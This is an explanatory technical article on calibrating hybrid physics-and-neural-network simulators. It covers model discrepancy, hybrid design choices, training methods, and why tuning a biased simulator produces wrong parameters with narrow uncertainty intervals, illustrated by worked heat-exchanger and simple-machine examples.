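# Hybrid simulators with neural network corrections: systematic bias and the uncertainty they report

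## What is a hybrid simulator, and what does its calibration involve?

A hybrid simulator, or hybrid model, is a computer model of a physical system that combines equations from physics or engineering with a function fitted to data, often a neural network. The equations express what engineers already know about the system, and the fitted function makes up for what the equations leave out or get wrong. Engineers build such models for chemical reactors, power plants, oil wells and similar equipment, mostly to predict how the equipment will behave under untried conditions.

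Suppose an engineer at a refinery has to predict the temperature at which hot oil leaves a water-cooled heat exchanger. She has a simulator built from heat balances and standard correlations. Its predictions match the thermometer at high water flow, but at low flow the oil comes out about 4 °C hotter than predicted. This is because the simulator's equations spread the water evenly over the tubes, while in the real exchanger some tubes get very little. Individual readings also scatter by about half a degree. Taking more readings and averaging them removes the scatter but not the 4 °C error, which has the same sign every time.

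She can adjust a number inside the simulator or add a correction to its output. Most hybrid models involve both, and much of the difficulty comes from fitting both to the same measurements.

### The equation

Statisticians write her situation in one line:

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

The equation comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan's *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001). The engineer obtains the equation's terms in different ways.

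| Term | Meaning | In the heat exchanger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | a measurement of the real system | the thermometer reading at the oil outlet | known for past conditions |
| x | conditions that engineers set or measure | flow rates and inlet temperatures | known |
| η(x, θ) | the simulator's output | the computed outlet temperature | known once θ is fixed: anyone can run it |
| θ | calibration parameters, quantities inside the simulator that nobody measures directly | the thermal resistance of deposits on the tubes | tuned |
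| δ(x) | model discrepancy, the systematic difference that remains | about 4 °C at low flow, near zero at high flow | learned |
| ε | noise | the half-degree scatter | random |

O’Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, writes ζ(x) for reality itself, the value that a noise-free instrument would show, so that ζ(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x). Leave δ out and the equation becomes an ordinary regression problem, which is how many engineers still treat it. O'Hagan's objection is that no value of θ makes a real simulator equal to reality everywhere. (The 2001 version also multiplied the simulator's output by an unknown constant. Sung and Tuo, in *A review on computer model calibration*, note that most later work sets it to 1.)

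The size of the discrepancy depends on the choice of θ, so *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) divides it into two parts, though the thermometer readings show only their sum. The "intrinsic" discrepancy remains even at the true parameter values, because the simulator's equations are idealized; the uneven water flow is an example. The "parametric" discrepancy comes from using a wrong θ and vanishes when θ is right.

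If θ has a true value, then δ, the difference between reality and the simulator at that value, is a definite function, whether or not anyone can recover it. Some practitioners nevertheless doubt that δ is a real quantity. According to the *Discussion* page in mogp-emulator's software documentation, there is no "true" discrepancy to find, only a convenient statistical stand-in for an extremely complex difference. This fairly describes how people choose the statistical model for δ.

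### Tuning, correcting and speeding up

Tuning θ means searching for the parameter values that bring the simulator closest to the measurements. The traditional method is least squares, which chooses the θ that minimizes the sum of (zᵢ − η(xᵢ, θ))² over all measurements i. Sung and Tuo cite a 1962 paper as an early example. This step is called calibration in the literature, but the same word is used for intervals that contain the truth at their stated rate, so "parameter calibration" is a safer name. Tuning does not change the simulator's equations, so if no single deposit resistance reproduces both the low-flow and the high-flow readings, the best-fitting value leaves some error at both.

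A learned correction is fitted to the error that remains after tuning. *Hybrid Physics-ML Model for Forward Osmosis Flux with Complete Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) models forward osmosis, in which a difference in salt concentration draws water through a membrane. It takes the measured water flux, subtracts the flux that a physical model predicts, and fits a function to the difference. The final prediction is the physical flux plus the fitted difference. The function is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats an unknown curve as random, with similar values at nearby inputs, and returns a variance with each prediction. A neural network's output could be added to the physical flux in the same way, but it would not come with a variance.

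A surrogate, by contrast, is built for speed. One run of a detailed simulator can take minutes, hours or days (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026, *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*), and tasks such as tuning need many runs. So analysts run the simulator at a limited set of well-spread inputs, fit a fast function to the outputs, and then use that function in place of the simulator. They use no plant measurements at any stage. A perfect surrogate of the refinery simulator would therefore match every new simulator run, but its predictions would still be 4 °C too low at low flow.

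A surrogate for the simulator is easy to confuse with a correction to it. When the simulator is slow, Kennedy and O'Hagan's method uses two similar-looking Gaussian processes, one as a surrogate for the simulator η and one for the discrepancy δ. Terminology adds to the confusion. *Learning and Optimization with Bayesian Hybrid Models* (Eugene, Gao and Dowling, 2019) uses "surrogate" for all three of the models it compares, including a hybrid fitted to observations. When a paper reports a small surrogate error, readers should therefore check whether the surrogate was compared with the simulator or with the plant.

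### Parameters with a true value

How much a wrong θ matters depends on what kind of parameter it is. Li and Xiong distinguish physical parameters, which have a scientific meaning outside the simulator, from tuning parameters, which exist only to make the model work. The resistance of the deposits is a physical parameter. It has a true value, and the refinery might use it to decide when to clean the tubes. A multiplier added to a friction formula to improve the fit is a tuning parameter, and nobody needs to know its "true" value.

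Eugene and colleagues have a toy example in which the difference is hard to miss. They generated artificial data for a projectile using equations with air drag and a gravitational acceleration g of 9.8 m/s², and added noise with a standard deviation of 5 m to each distance. Then they gave six shots to a simpler model that ignores drag:

distance = (2v²/g) sin ψ cos ψ

Here v is the launch speed and ψ the launch angle, so x is the pair (v, ψ) and θ is g. In one of the three training sets, fitting g to the six shots gave an average estimate of 35.9 m/s². This estimate is useful for tuning because stronger gravity shortens the shots, roughly as drag did, but it is far from the true value of about 9.8 m/s². The error is obvious because g is well known, whereas an engineer who tunes the resistance of deposits inside a closed exchanger has no known value to check against.

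Eugene and colleagues next used each model to aim at a target 100 m away, once for each training set. The tuned simple model overshot by 39 to 41 m, a Gaussian process with no physics by 18 to 32 m, and the hybrid, which adds a Gaussian-process correction to the simple model, by 13 to 18 m. Nine shots at one target are weak evidence for ranking the methods, but the example illustrates how predictions can improve while a parameter estimate stays wrong. They estimated g before training the correction on the remaining error, so the hybrid presumably aimed better with much the same impossible value of g.

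For that reason O'Hagan wants analysts to say what they are tuning for. He considers the discrepancy important but easy to deal with if they want to predict within the range of conditions already measured. He thinks it needs much more care if they want to learn a physical parameter or predict outside that range. Li and Xiong add that the best-fitting θ need not be the physical one, even when the data are good enough to determine the best fit exactly.

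### What is uncertain, and what an interval promises

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or natural variation, and epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge or data. In the heat exchanger, the half-degree scatter is aleatoric. The engineer's epistemic uncertainty includes the deposit resistance and the value of δ at flow rates she has never run. More measurements can reduce epistemic uncertainty, at least in the conditions where she takes them, but they don't reduce the scatter of the next reading.

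The border between noise and missing knowledge depends on what people record. If the scatter turns out to follow the outdoor temperature, which nobody had logged, then part of what she called noise was missing knowledge. Eugene and colleagues therefore count an omitted variable as epistemic, along with missing physics.

Systematic bias also counts as epistemic uncertainty, but only when its size is unknown. The engineer can subtract a bias of known size, but she does not know how large the bias is where she has not compared the simulator with the plant.

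Intervals also come in different kinds. An interval for a parameter describes the uncertainty about θ given the data, while a prediction interval describes where a future measurement is likely to fall. Suppose readings scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C and the engineer takes 100 independent readings at one operating point. She then knows the average outlet temperature there to within about ±0.1 °C, with 95% probability, but the next single reading will still vary by about ±1 °C around that average. An interval for a fitted quantity, such as θ, can keep shrinking as data accumulate, but a correct prediction interval can't be narrower than the noise allows. Neither interval accounts for the 4 °C unless the calculation has a term for it.

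Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside a model's stated intervals. It is used to test whether those intervals are as reliable as claimed. Of 200 prediction intervals stated at 95%, about 190 should contain the measurement that follows. If the cases are independent, a count from about 184 to 196 is within normal chance variation. A count of 160 would mean a coverage of 80%, so the model would be overconfident.

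Overall coverage, the share of all measurements that fall inside a model's intervals, can hide poor coverage under particular conditions, even where the intervals are wide. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning Under Small-Data Constraints* (2026) reports coverage by depth of cut for abrasive waterjet milling, a process that carves material with a jet of water and grit. The intervals were meant to contain 90% of the measurements. For cuts shallower than 0.3 mm, coverage was close to or above 90% for both a plain Gaussian process and a hybrid with a Gaussian-process correction. Between 0.3 and 1.0 mm, the plain model's intervals still contained about 88% of the measurements, while the hybrid's contained only about 58%, despite being wider on average. The hybrid's physical part had a systematic error at those depths, which shifted the intervals away from the measurements. This is the same problem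 the refinery had at low flow, except that here the model already included a correction.

### Two traditions

Neural-network hybrids began in chemical engineering. *A hybrid neural network‐first principles approach to process modeling* (Psichogios and Ungar, 1992) modelled a bioreactor with a partial set of physical equations and used a neural network to estimate the process parameters that nobody could measure or derive. In the same year, Su and colleagues placed a network outside a physical model of a polymer reaction to correct the mismatch between the model and the data, according to *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Dynamic Process Operations with Limited Physical Knowledge* (Velioglu, Zhai and colleagues, 2024). Engineers also call such models grey-box models, although *A review and perspective on hybrid modeling methodologies* (Schweidtmann, Zhang and von Stosch, 2024) uses that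 name for a wider class.

Hybrid simulators were attractive because they could be accurate with little data. Schweidtmann and colleagues credit the 1992 bioreactor work with better extrapolation, smaller data requirements and more insight into the process, but they do not list uncertainty intervals among the benefits. To illustrate the saving in data, they describe a system with three inputs, which takes 2³ = 8 experiments to explore at two levels each. If theory already determines how one of the inputs acts, four experiments are enough.

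Kennedy and O'Hagan, both statisticians, were dissatisfied with the uncertainty intervals on simulator predictions. Analysts typically tuned a simulator by ad hoc fitting and then predicted with the fitted values. Kennedy and O'Hagan's 2001 method was meant to include all sources of uncertainty in the prediction, including the remaining uncertainty about θ, and to correct for simulator error that remains even at the best-fitting values. They tested it on a radiation release at Tomsk and a simulated nuclear accident.

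The two lines of work developed largely separately, one focused on accuracy and the other on quantifying uncertainty. There has been some contact between them. *Advances in Bayesian Probabilistic Modeling for Industrial Applications* (2020) describes a system at General Electric built on Kennedy and O'Hagan's framework, and Eugene and colleagues explained the equation term by term to process engineers. But a gap remains. Samadi and Schuppert (2026), in *From Hybrid Mechanistic—Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI*, find that designers of hybrid models have paid comparatively little attention to epistemic uncertainty in the physical part. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a systematic review of models that forecast equipment failure, concludes that those models rarely supply uncertainty estimates reliable enough to base decisions on.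 On the statistical side, Collins and colleagues leave neural networks out of their review of surrogates because, in many practical settings, the networks' uncertainty estimates are not yet as reliable as those of Gaussian processes.

The plant models tend to contain neural networks, while much of the theory about θ, δ and their intervals concerns Gaussian processes. A network trained as usual to minimize squared error returns a single number for each input, and putting an interval around that number requires a separate method.

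## Where does the neural network enter the simulator, and how is it trained?

The refinery engineer could add a neural network's output to the temperature her simulator computes, or she could use a network to supply a number the simulator needs for its calculation. Her choice determines which errors the network can remove and whether the combined model still conserves mass and energy. In the equations below, f_w is a neural network with adjustable weights w, and ẑ is the hybrid model's prediction.

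### A correction added to the output

ẑ = η(x, θ) + f_w(x)

Chemical engineers call this the parallel design, because the simulator and the network both receive the conditions x and neither receives the other's result. The network estimates the discrepancy δ(x). It can remove any systematic error in a measured output, as long as the error depends only on quantities in x. If the error also depends on how long ago the tubes were cleaned, and x doesn't include that, the network can only correct the average error. Unmeasured quantities, such as the temperature of the tube walls, keep the simulator's error.

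This design can also break a conservation law. Suppose that 10 kg of oil flows through the exchanger every second, and that heating a kilogram of it by 1 °C takes 2.1 kJ. Adding 4 °C to the oil's outlet temperature means that the oil gives up 84 kW less heat than the simulator calculated. The simulator's result for the water has not changed, so in the combined model the water absorbs 84 kW more than the oil gives up. At a water flow of 2 kg/s, this makes the computed water outlet temperature about 10 °C too high.

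The engineer can fix this by correcting only the oil temperature and then recalculating the water temperature from the heat balance. *Modeling chemical processes using prior knowledge and neural networks* (Thompson and Kramer, 1994) applies a similar idea to penicillin fermentation. Its network compensates for the errors of a simple process model, and the result must satisfy mass and component balances.

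In a variant of the parallel design, the network receives the simulator's output as an extra input and produces the final prediction ẑ = f_w(x, η(x, θ)). The error can then depend on the simulator's prediction, which often makes it easier to fit. But the physical equations no longer constrain the final prediction, and a network output of zero now means a prediction of zero instead of the simulator's uncorrected prediction.

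### An unknown rate inside the balances

In the bioreactor model of Psichogios and Ungar, the network sits inside the equations. The reactor is a fed-batch tank, in which cells grow while operators feed in nutrients. Mass balances for such a tank are easy to write down, but the growth rate of the cells is not. In simplified form, with B for the mass of cells, G for the mass of sugar and F for the sugar fed in per hour:

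dB/dt = μB

dG/dt = F − μB/Y

μ = f_w(sugar concentration, temperature)

Y is the yield, the grams of cells that grow from one gram of sugar. The network supplies only the growth rate μ, and a solver then computes how B and G change. Engineers call this the serial design.

With 10 g of cells, a growth rate of 0.2 per hour and a yield of 0.5, the cells gain 2 g and use 4 g of sugar per hour. If the network wrongly returns a rate of 0.3, they gain 3 g and use 6 g. The sugar used still matches the growth, whatever the network's weights. But the balance doesn't stop the computed mass of sugar from going negative if the network returns a positive rate after the sugar has run out.

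A serial network can correct errors in the rate it supplies, but not errors in the balance equations that use that rate. If the true yield is 0.4, or if some cells die and the equations have no term for death, then no growth rate fits both the cell and sugar measurements. Training will produce a compromise between the two fits, and the learned μ will absorb part of an error that has nothing to do with growth.

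### Parameters that depend on operating conditions

When a simulator already has a parameter for the uncertain quantity, a network can replace its constant value:

ẑ = η(x, f_w(x))

In the heat exchanger, the network could make the effective heat-transfer area depend on the water flow. This would match the real fault, which is that some tubes get little water at low flow. Both outlet temperatures would then change together, and the heat balance would still hold. However, the network can only produce outputs that some value of θ could have produced.

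*On the Automatic Discovery of Optimal Hybrid First Principles* (Mukherjee, Giridhar and Bhattacharyya, 2026) shows how much the choice of design matters by comparing several on the same chemical process. A detailed model generated the data, and a simpler model was used to reproduce them. In a unit that cools a gas stream and separates it into vapour and liquid, a network supplied one heat-transfer parameter and three equilibrium ratios. For two outputs, the liquid flow and the acetone fraction in the vapour, the training errors were three to five times smaller than with the best additive correction. When all ten outputs were fitted this way, however, the error in the vapour temperature was 108 K, compared with 64 K for the simulator without a network.

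The reactor upstream gave a worse result. Its only adjustable parameter was the reaction's rate constant, and letting a network vary it raised the error in the outlet temperature from 150 K to 865 K. Mukherjee and colleagues don't analyse the cause, but a likely one is that their temperature equation divides by the amount of acetone left, so a rate constant that uses up nearly all the acetone produces extremely high temperatures. All of these predictions satisfied the simulator's own equations, so satisfying them doesn't show that a prediction is accurate.

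### A network inside a differential equation

A network can also add a missing term to the rate of change:

ds/dt = g(s, x, θ) + f_w(s, x)

Here s is the state of the system, such as the temperatures and masses at one moment, and g contains the known physics. This form is usually called a universal differential equation because a neural network can approximate almost any missing term. The solver advances both terms together, so a correction at one moment affects every later state, including states that nobody measures. This design suits a missing process, such as heat loss through a wall that the simulator treats as perfectly insulated. It is unsuitable for correcting a thermometer that always reads 1 °C high, because that error isn't in the dynamics.

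How the network's correction enters the equations determines whether the simulator conserves mass. An unconstrained correction to each tank's mass balance can create or destroy liquid. If the network instead predicts an unknown flow from one tank to another, and the model subtracts that flow from the first tank and adds it to the second, the correction does not change the total mass, whatever the network predicts.

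In *PhysCoRe*, Yin, Tao and colleagues (2026) built a related model for robots that handle soft objects. Their simulator represents a rope or a lump of Play-Doh as particles that exchange momentum with a grid. After the physical equations update the grid velocities, a network adds a small correction, and the simulator passes the result back to the particles. The data were 12 real recordings of a person lifting, pushing, stretching and squeezing objects. The correction reduced the distance between predicted and observed shapes by 13% for elastic objects and 18% for objects that deform permanently.

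Yin and colleagues point out that passing the correction through the grid keeps the simulator's momentum structure to first order, but this applies only to the transfer between grid and particles. The velocity corrections themselves can still add momentum, since nothing forces them to cancel. Some of this added momentum may be correct, because contact and friction push on the object and the simulator models them slightly wrong.

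All these hybrids differ from physics-informed neural networks. In those, as Velioglu and colleagues explain, the network alone makes the prediction, and physical laws enter only through penalty terms during training. These penalties keep violations of a mass balance small but don't rule them out.

### Training the correction after the simulator

The simplest way to train an additive correction has two stages. The engineer tunes θ by least squares, as she would without a network, and then keeps the tuned value θ̂ fixed. For each measurement she computes the error left over, rᵢ = zᵢ − η(xᵢ, θ̂). She trains the network on these errors by minimizing the loss

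L(w) = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − f_w(xᵢ))²

A program calculates the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The engineer stops the training when the error on a separate set of measurements stops falling. To test the finished model, she needs a third set that she has not yet used.

This example uses invented numbers for four water flows q at the heat exchanger. Each measured temperature is the average of many readings. The "network" is a single unit, f_w(q) = w · max(0, 6 − q), which adds nothing when q is above 6 kg/s.

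| Water flow (kg/s) | Simulator (°C) | Measured (°C) | Error left over (°C) | Correction after training (°C) | Hybrid (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.0 | 82.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 82.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 73.0 |
| 6 | 66.0 | 66.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 66.0 |
| 8 | 62.0 | 61.9 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 62.0 |

Training starts at w = 0, where the correction is zero and the loss is about 5.0. The slope of the loss there is −10, so with a step size of 0.05 the weight moves to 0.5, and the loss falls to about 1.3. The next step takes the weight to 0.75 and the loss to about 0.3. Further steps approach w = 1, where the loss is 0.005. The trained correction adds 3 °C at a flow of 3 kg/s, between two measured points. It would also add 5 °C at 1 kg/s, where no measurement supports it. A real network has many such units and learns where each one bends, but it is trained the same way.

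Two-stage training works even with a closed commercial simulator, because the engineer only has to run the simulator, not differentiate it. But she tunes θ in the first stage as if the discrepancy did not exist, and the second stage can't undo that.

In the serial design, there is no residual to fit because nobody measures the growth rate itself. Mukherjee and colleagues instead estimate the parameter values that would make the simulator match the data, then train the network to predict those estimates from the operating conditions. Storing the estimates lets them try many networks without repeating the computationally intensive estimation. But any error in the estimates enters the network's training data.

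### Fitting both together

The alternative is to adjust θ and w at the same time:

L(θ, w) = (1/n) Σ (zᵢ − η(xᵢ, θ) − f_w(xᵢ))²

This requires the slope of the simulator's output with respect to θ. For a serial network, the program must also calculate how the weights affect the growth rate, how the growth rate affects the cell mass the solver predicts, and how that prediction affects the loss. A differentiable solver makes this possible by calculating derivatives along with the simulation, so the network can train directly on measured cell masses without growth rates having to be estimated first.

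Mukherjee and colleagues warn that joint fitting can become intractable even for problems of moderate size. The simulator may be slow, many combinations of parameters may fit almost equally well, and the simulator and the network may need different software. If the correction is additive, a positive value raises the predicted oil temperature, as do thicker deposits on the tubes, so joint training can also shift part of the effect from one to the other with little change in the fit. Penalizing the size of the correction is one way to keep the network from fitting effects that the simulator should model.

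Yin and colleagues combine the two approaches. They first train a network to infer an object's stiffness from 1,120 simulated episodes with known stiffness. Then they freeze that network and train the velocity correction on real recordings, with derivatives passing through the simulator. Training the correction therefore can't distort the stiffness estimates, but the correction has to compensate for any errors in them as well as for the simulator's errors.

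### Errors that build up over time

A simulator of a changing process uses each predicted state as the starting point for the next. Suppose that every step adds a small error b, and that the system multiplies any existing error by a. After N steps the error is

b(1 + a + a² + … + a^(N−1))

If each one-minute step adds an error of b = 0.1 kg to the computed contents of a tank, the total error after an hour depends heavily on a. If every error persists (a = 1), the total is 6 kg. If some process removes a tenth of the error at each step (a = 0.9), the total levels off near 1 kg. If errors grow by 5% per step (a = 1.05), it reaches about 35 kg. Neural emulators, which replace the solver completely, have the same problem because they often predict each frame from the previous ones, as Köhler (2026) describes in *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back*.

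One-step training hides this because the program starts each step from a measured state, so errors don't carry over from one step to the next. A bias of 0.1 kg is hard to see in one step if the measurements scatter by 0.5 kg. One-step training also doesn't expose the network to the slightly wrong states that its own errors will produce later.

In multi-step training, the program runs the hybrid model freely for many steps and adds up the errors along the way. Over those steps the small bias grows to several kilograms, so removing it lowers the loss substantially. However, the derivatives must pass through every step, which takes memory and can make them extremely large or vanishingly small. Yin and colleagues therefore apply their correction only at intervals and train on segments of each run. Their comparison of results with and without the correction supports the correction but doesn't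 measure how much multi-step training contributed.

### Starting at zero and capping the correction

A network with random weights returns random corrections, and these can wreck the solver's simulation before training has begun. Yin and colleagues set the weights of the network's last layer to zero, so the hybrid model starts identical to the simulator. The earlier layers keep their random weights, because training would usually stall if every layer started at zero.

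They also cap each component of the correction with the formula

Δv = δ_max · tanh(network output)

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no component of the correction can exceed δ_max in size. Choosing δ_max requires some knowledge of how wrong the simulator is. A cap of 3 °C on the heat exchanger's correction would leave at least 1 °C of the low-flow error uncorrected, however long the network trained. In a time-stepping model, the cap applies to each correction separately, so many small corrections with the same sign can still add up to a large one.

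Another safeguard checks the inputs instead of the correction. Hybrid models can be inaccurate far from their training data, so *Hybrid Modeling Bioreactor Systems Using First Principles and Deep Neural Networks Constraints* (2017) uses a confidence interval and the convex hull of the data to test whether a prediction lies within the model's valid domain. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains all the training points. Control software can apply the same test while it searches for the best feeding rate, to avoid operating conditions outside this domain.

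### A corrector for heating and cooling systems

*Scalable Physics-Informed Neural Differential Equations and Data-Driven Algorithms for HVAC Systems* (Zhai, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) uses several of these safeguards in a model of a building's heating and cooling system. Refrigerant circulates between two compressors, two indoor heat exchangers and one outdoor heat exchanger. Trained networks model the individual components, and a solver connects them through mass and energy balances. Small component errors add up when the networks run together, so a further network corrects the refrigerant mass and the internal energy of each indoor exchanger.

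Zhai and colleagues' corrector has four outputs, each capped with a tanh function. The program smooths these corrections over time, then adds them to the model's predictions. If a corrected value falls outside the valid range, the program keeps the original prediction. They trained the corrector on 850 time steps from one simulation and then applied it to that entire simulation.

Zhai and colleagues promise results on real datasets in their introduction, but the reference values for the corrector come from Dymola, a commercial simulation program. The corrector therefore brings a fast surrogate closer to a detailed simulator and to any bias that simulator has. They plot the improvement but give no separate error figure for the corrector, and the plots cover the same run that supplied the training data. That is weak evidence that the corrector would work on another day's operation, let alone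 on a real building.

The corrector's additive design can also undo a balance that the solver has enforced. The refrigerant circulates in a closed loop, so any mass added to the indoor exchangers must come from elsewhere in the loop, but the corrector's equations do not include this condition.

### Choosing the design automatically

Engineers usually pick a design from experience. Mukherjee and colleagues let a program choose it, separately for different outputs. The program keeps the simulator's own prediction wherever it is accurate enough. For the other outputs it tries an additive correction, a network that receives the simulator's results, a network that supplies parameters, and a combination in which information flows both ways. It adds possible network inputs one at a time, starting with those most strongly correlated with the outputs, and scores each candidate with the corrected Akaike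 information criterion:

AICc = −2 ln(likelihood) + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters and n the number of data points. A lower score is better, so a larger network is preferred only if its fit improves enough to offset the extra weights. When a new input does not lower the score, the program abandons that line of search. Outputs that are still too inaccurate go to a second round, which can use a different design.

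For the reactor, the program tested 29 candidates in about 22 seconds. Trying every combination of inputs would have required testing 1,023 candidates for a single design. The shorter search can miss two inputs that help only when used together.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested the method on measured data from a superheater, which heats steam in a 600 MW gas-fired power plant. They considered its heat-transfer parameters well known, so they allowed only designs that don't change them. The simulator predicted six of eight temperatures with a typical (root-mean-square) error below 5 °C. For the other two, the program chose a 58-weight network that takes the simulator's results as input, which reduced the errors from 12.7 and 8.2 °C to 2.1 and 1.5 °C. A network that corrected all eight temperatures needed 176 weights.

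The result was worse with the added requirement that no single error exceed 10 °C. The program now chose a network with 189 weights, which met both limits for only three of the eight temperatures. The 176-weight network met them for four but had a worse score. AICc favors a good average fit, so engineers who care about the largest errors need to test for them separately.

The score also does not account for conservation. In the cooling and separation unit, the program's final model takes the vapour flow from one network and the liquid flow from a simulator with network-supplied parameters. Nothing makes the two flows add up to the flow entering the unit. The three fractions that describe the liquid's composition also come from different parts of the model, so they need not add up to 100%.

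## Why does tuning a biased simulator give wrong parameters with narrow intervals?

Two-stage training starts by tuning θ as if the simulator had no systematic error. An example small enough to solve by hand shows what this does to θ. Brynjarsdóttir and O’Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, studied a "simple machine" that converts effort x into work. In the simulator, work is proportional to effort:

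η(x, β) = βx

The real machine loses some of the work to friction, and the lost share grows with the effort:

ζ(x) = 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x)

The parameter β is the efficiency the machine would have without friction. Its true value is 0.65, the slope of the real curve at x = 0, where there are no losses. At x = 4, a frictionless machine would deliver 2.60 units of work, while the real one delivers 2.17.

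### The value that least squares approaches

Take n measurements zᵢ = ζ(xᵢ) + εᵢ, with independent noise of standard deviation σ. The least-squares estimate of β is

β̂ = Σxᵢzᵢ/Σxᵢ² = Σxᵢζ(xᵢ)/Σxᵢ² + Σxᵢεᵢ/Σxᵢ²

The last term comes from the noise. It is zero on average, and its standard deviation is σ/√(Σxᵢ²), which shrinks as 1/√n because the sum grows in proportion to n. The term before it contains no noise. If the points are evenly spread over a range, it approaches

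β* = ∫xζ(x)dx / ∫x²dx

with both integrals taken over that range. Between x = 2 and x = 6 the integrals are 36.68 and 69.33, so β* = 0.529. The usual standard error describes only the noise term. As data accumulate, the interval therefore closes in on 0.529 and excludes 0.65.

O’Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives estimates of β for three ranges of x, with standard deviations in brackets:

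| Number of points | x from 0.1 to 2 | x from 0.1 to 4 | x from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.566 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

(For the middle range he prints a limit of 0.565, but the integral gives 0.566.)

In the last column, the estimate is about 5 standard deviations from the true value with 11 points, 11 standard deviations with 31 points, and 17 with 91 points. The only estimate close to the true value of 0.65, from 31 points in the first column, is close by chance, and the estimate from 91 points is further away. In that column, the 95% interval from 91 points just includes 0.65 because the noise is large compared with the bias. With four times as many points, the interval would be half as wide and would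 usually exclude the true value.

The bias is hard to detect from the quality of the fit. Between x = 2 and x = 6, the line 0.529x is never more than 0.17 from the real curve, which is less than the noise of about a quarter of a unit implied by the standard deviations in the table. O'Hagan remarks that even for this machine it takes a lot of data to see any curvature.

### Different data, different parameter

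The limit β* is a weighted average of the machine's actual efficiency, ζ(x)/x = 0.65/(1 + 0.05x), with weights proportional to x². The efficiency falls from 0.59 at x = 2 to 0.50 at x = 6. If all the measurements are between those points, β* must be between 0.50 and 0.59, however many measurements there are.

Measuring closer to x = 0 reduces the bias but increases the effect of noise. For points spread from 0 to a small b, the bias is roughly 0.024b, while the standard deviation is σ√3/(b√n). Halving b halves the bias and doubles the standard deviation, so restoring the original precision takes four times as many measurements.

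The dependence on range also provides a way to check the simulator. The 91-point estimates from the first and last columns, 0.611 and 0.528, differ by almost four times the standard deviation of their difference. A gap that large would be very unlikely if β were constant and the simulator were right. The comparison shows that the simulator is wrong, but it doesn't give the true value of β, since both estimates are too low.

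At the refinery, thicker deposits raise the computed oil temperature, so tuning to low-flow readings would make the deposits look thicker than they are. If the plant then ran at high flow for a month, the estimated thickness would fall even though nobody had cleaned the tubes. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) explains that, in general, tuning without a discrepancy term forces the simulator to fit data that its equations cannot reproduce, which often biases the parameters.

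With two parameters the errors are harder to follow. O'Hagan's second example is an object placed in a hot medium, which warms up and then cools along with the medium. The simulator is θ₁t·exp(−θ₂t), but the real cooling is not exponential. The true initial heating rate θ₁ is 10. Estimates from 91 points on each of three time ranges were 10.57, 11.11 and 12.77, with standard deviations between 0.11 and 0.19. Data from the earliest range gave the best estimate of the heating rate but the worst forecast of the peak, a maximum of 19.4 at time 5.0 instead of the real 12.2 at time 2.2. Data from the longest range gave nearly the right peak but the worst estimate of the heating rate.

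Gu and Wang report in *An improved approach to Bayesian computer model calibration and prediction* (2017) that this behaviour of least squares is general. They cite proofs that, under mild conditions, the estimate approaches the θ that minimizes ∫(ζ(x) − η(x, θ))²dx, which is the best-fitting value over the region measured.

### Adding a Gaussian process for the discrepancy

Kennedy and O'Hagan address this problem by estimating the discrepancy δ along with θ. They treat δ as a random curve drawn from a Gaussian process, so its heights at any set of x values follow a joint normal distribution. The analyst specifies the average curve, the typical size of departures from it, and how quickly the correlation between the heights at two points falls as the points move apart. In the common version, the average is zero everywhere, so before any data are used, the discrepancy is as likely to be positive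 as negative.

For each trial value of θ, the program subtracts the simulator's output from the measurements. It then calculates how probable the remaining errors r would be as the sum of such a curve and noise:

likelihood ∝ |Σ|^(−1/2) · exp(−½ rᵀΣ⁻¹r), with Σ = τ²R + σ²I

Here τ is the typical size of the discrepancy, R is the matrix of correlations between its values at the measured points, and I is the identity matrix, which represents independent noise. The prior distribution for θ describes which values the analyst considered plausible before seeing the data. Multiplying it by the likelihood gives the posterior distribution, which is used to compute the interval for θ. With τ = 0 and a flat prior, the most probable θ is the least-squares estimate.

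The correlations change how much we can learn about θ from the data. With independent noise, ten positive errors in a row are strong evidence that the simulator's line is too low, but if a smooth discrepancy is possible, one bump in that discrepancy could explain all ten.

Gu and Wang measured this loss of information in a simulator whose output is a constant θ. They generated 200 observations at evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 from the Gaussian process that their statistical model assumed, so the model was exactly right. The process had mean zero, so the true θ was 0, and they compared the likelihood of θ = 0 with that of θ = 1. When the correlations extended across the whole interval, the log-likelihoods differed by only 0.93 on average, about as much as two independent observations would give. With correlations a tenth as long, the difference was 3.50, equivalent to about seven independent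 observations. If all 200 observations had been independent, the difference would have been 100.

For the simple machine, O’Hagan reports that adding the discrepancy makes the posterior distribution for β much broader. More data no longer make the error worse, but they do not improve the precision either, and the distribution still misses 0.65.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the discrepancy is δ(x) = ax, where a has a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation s, and that the prior for β is flat. The measurements are then z = (β + a)x + ε. Unlimited data on the range from 0.1 to 4 show that β + a = 0.566, but not how much of the sum is β, so β has a posterior standard deviation of s. Its 95% interval would run from 0.51 to 0.62 if the analyst chose s = 0.03, missing the true value, and from 0.47 to 0.66 with s = 0.05, which would contain it. The data cannot show which s is better,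 because they depend only on the sum. The curves of a Gaussian process are more flexible than ax, but they can also tilt up or down and have the same effect as a change in β.

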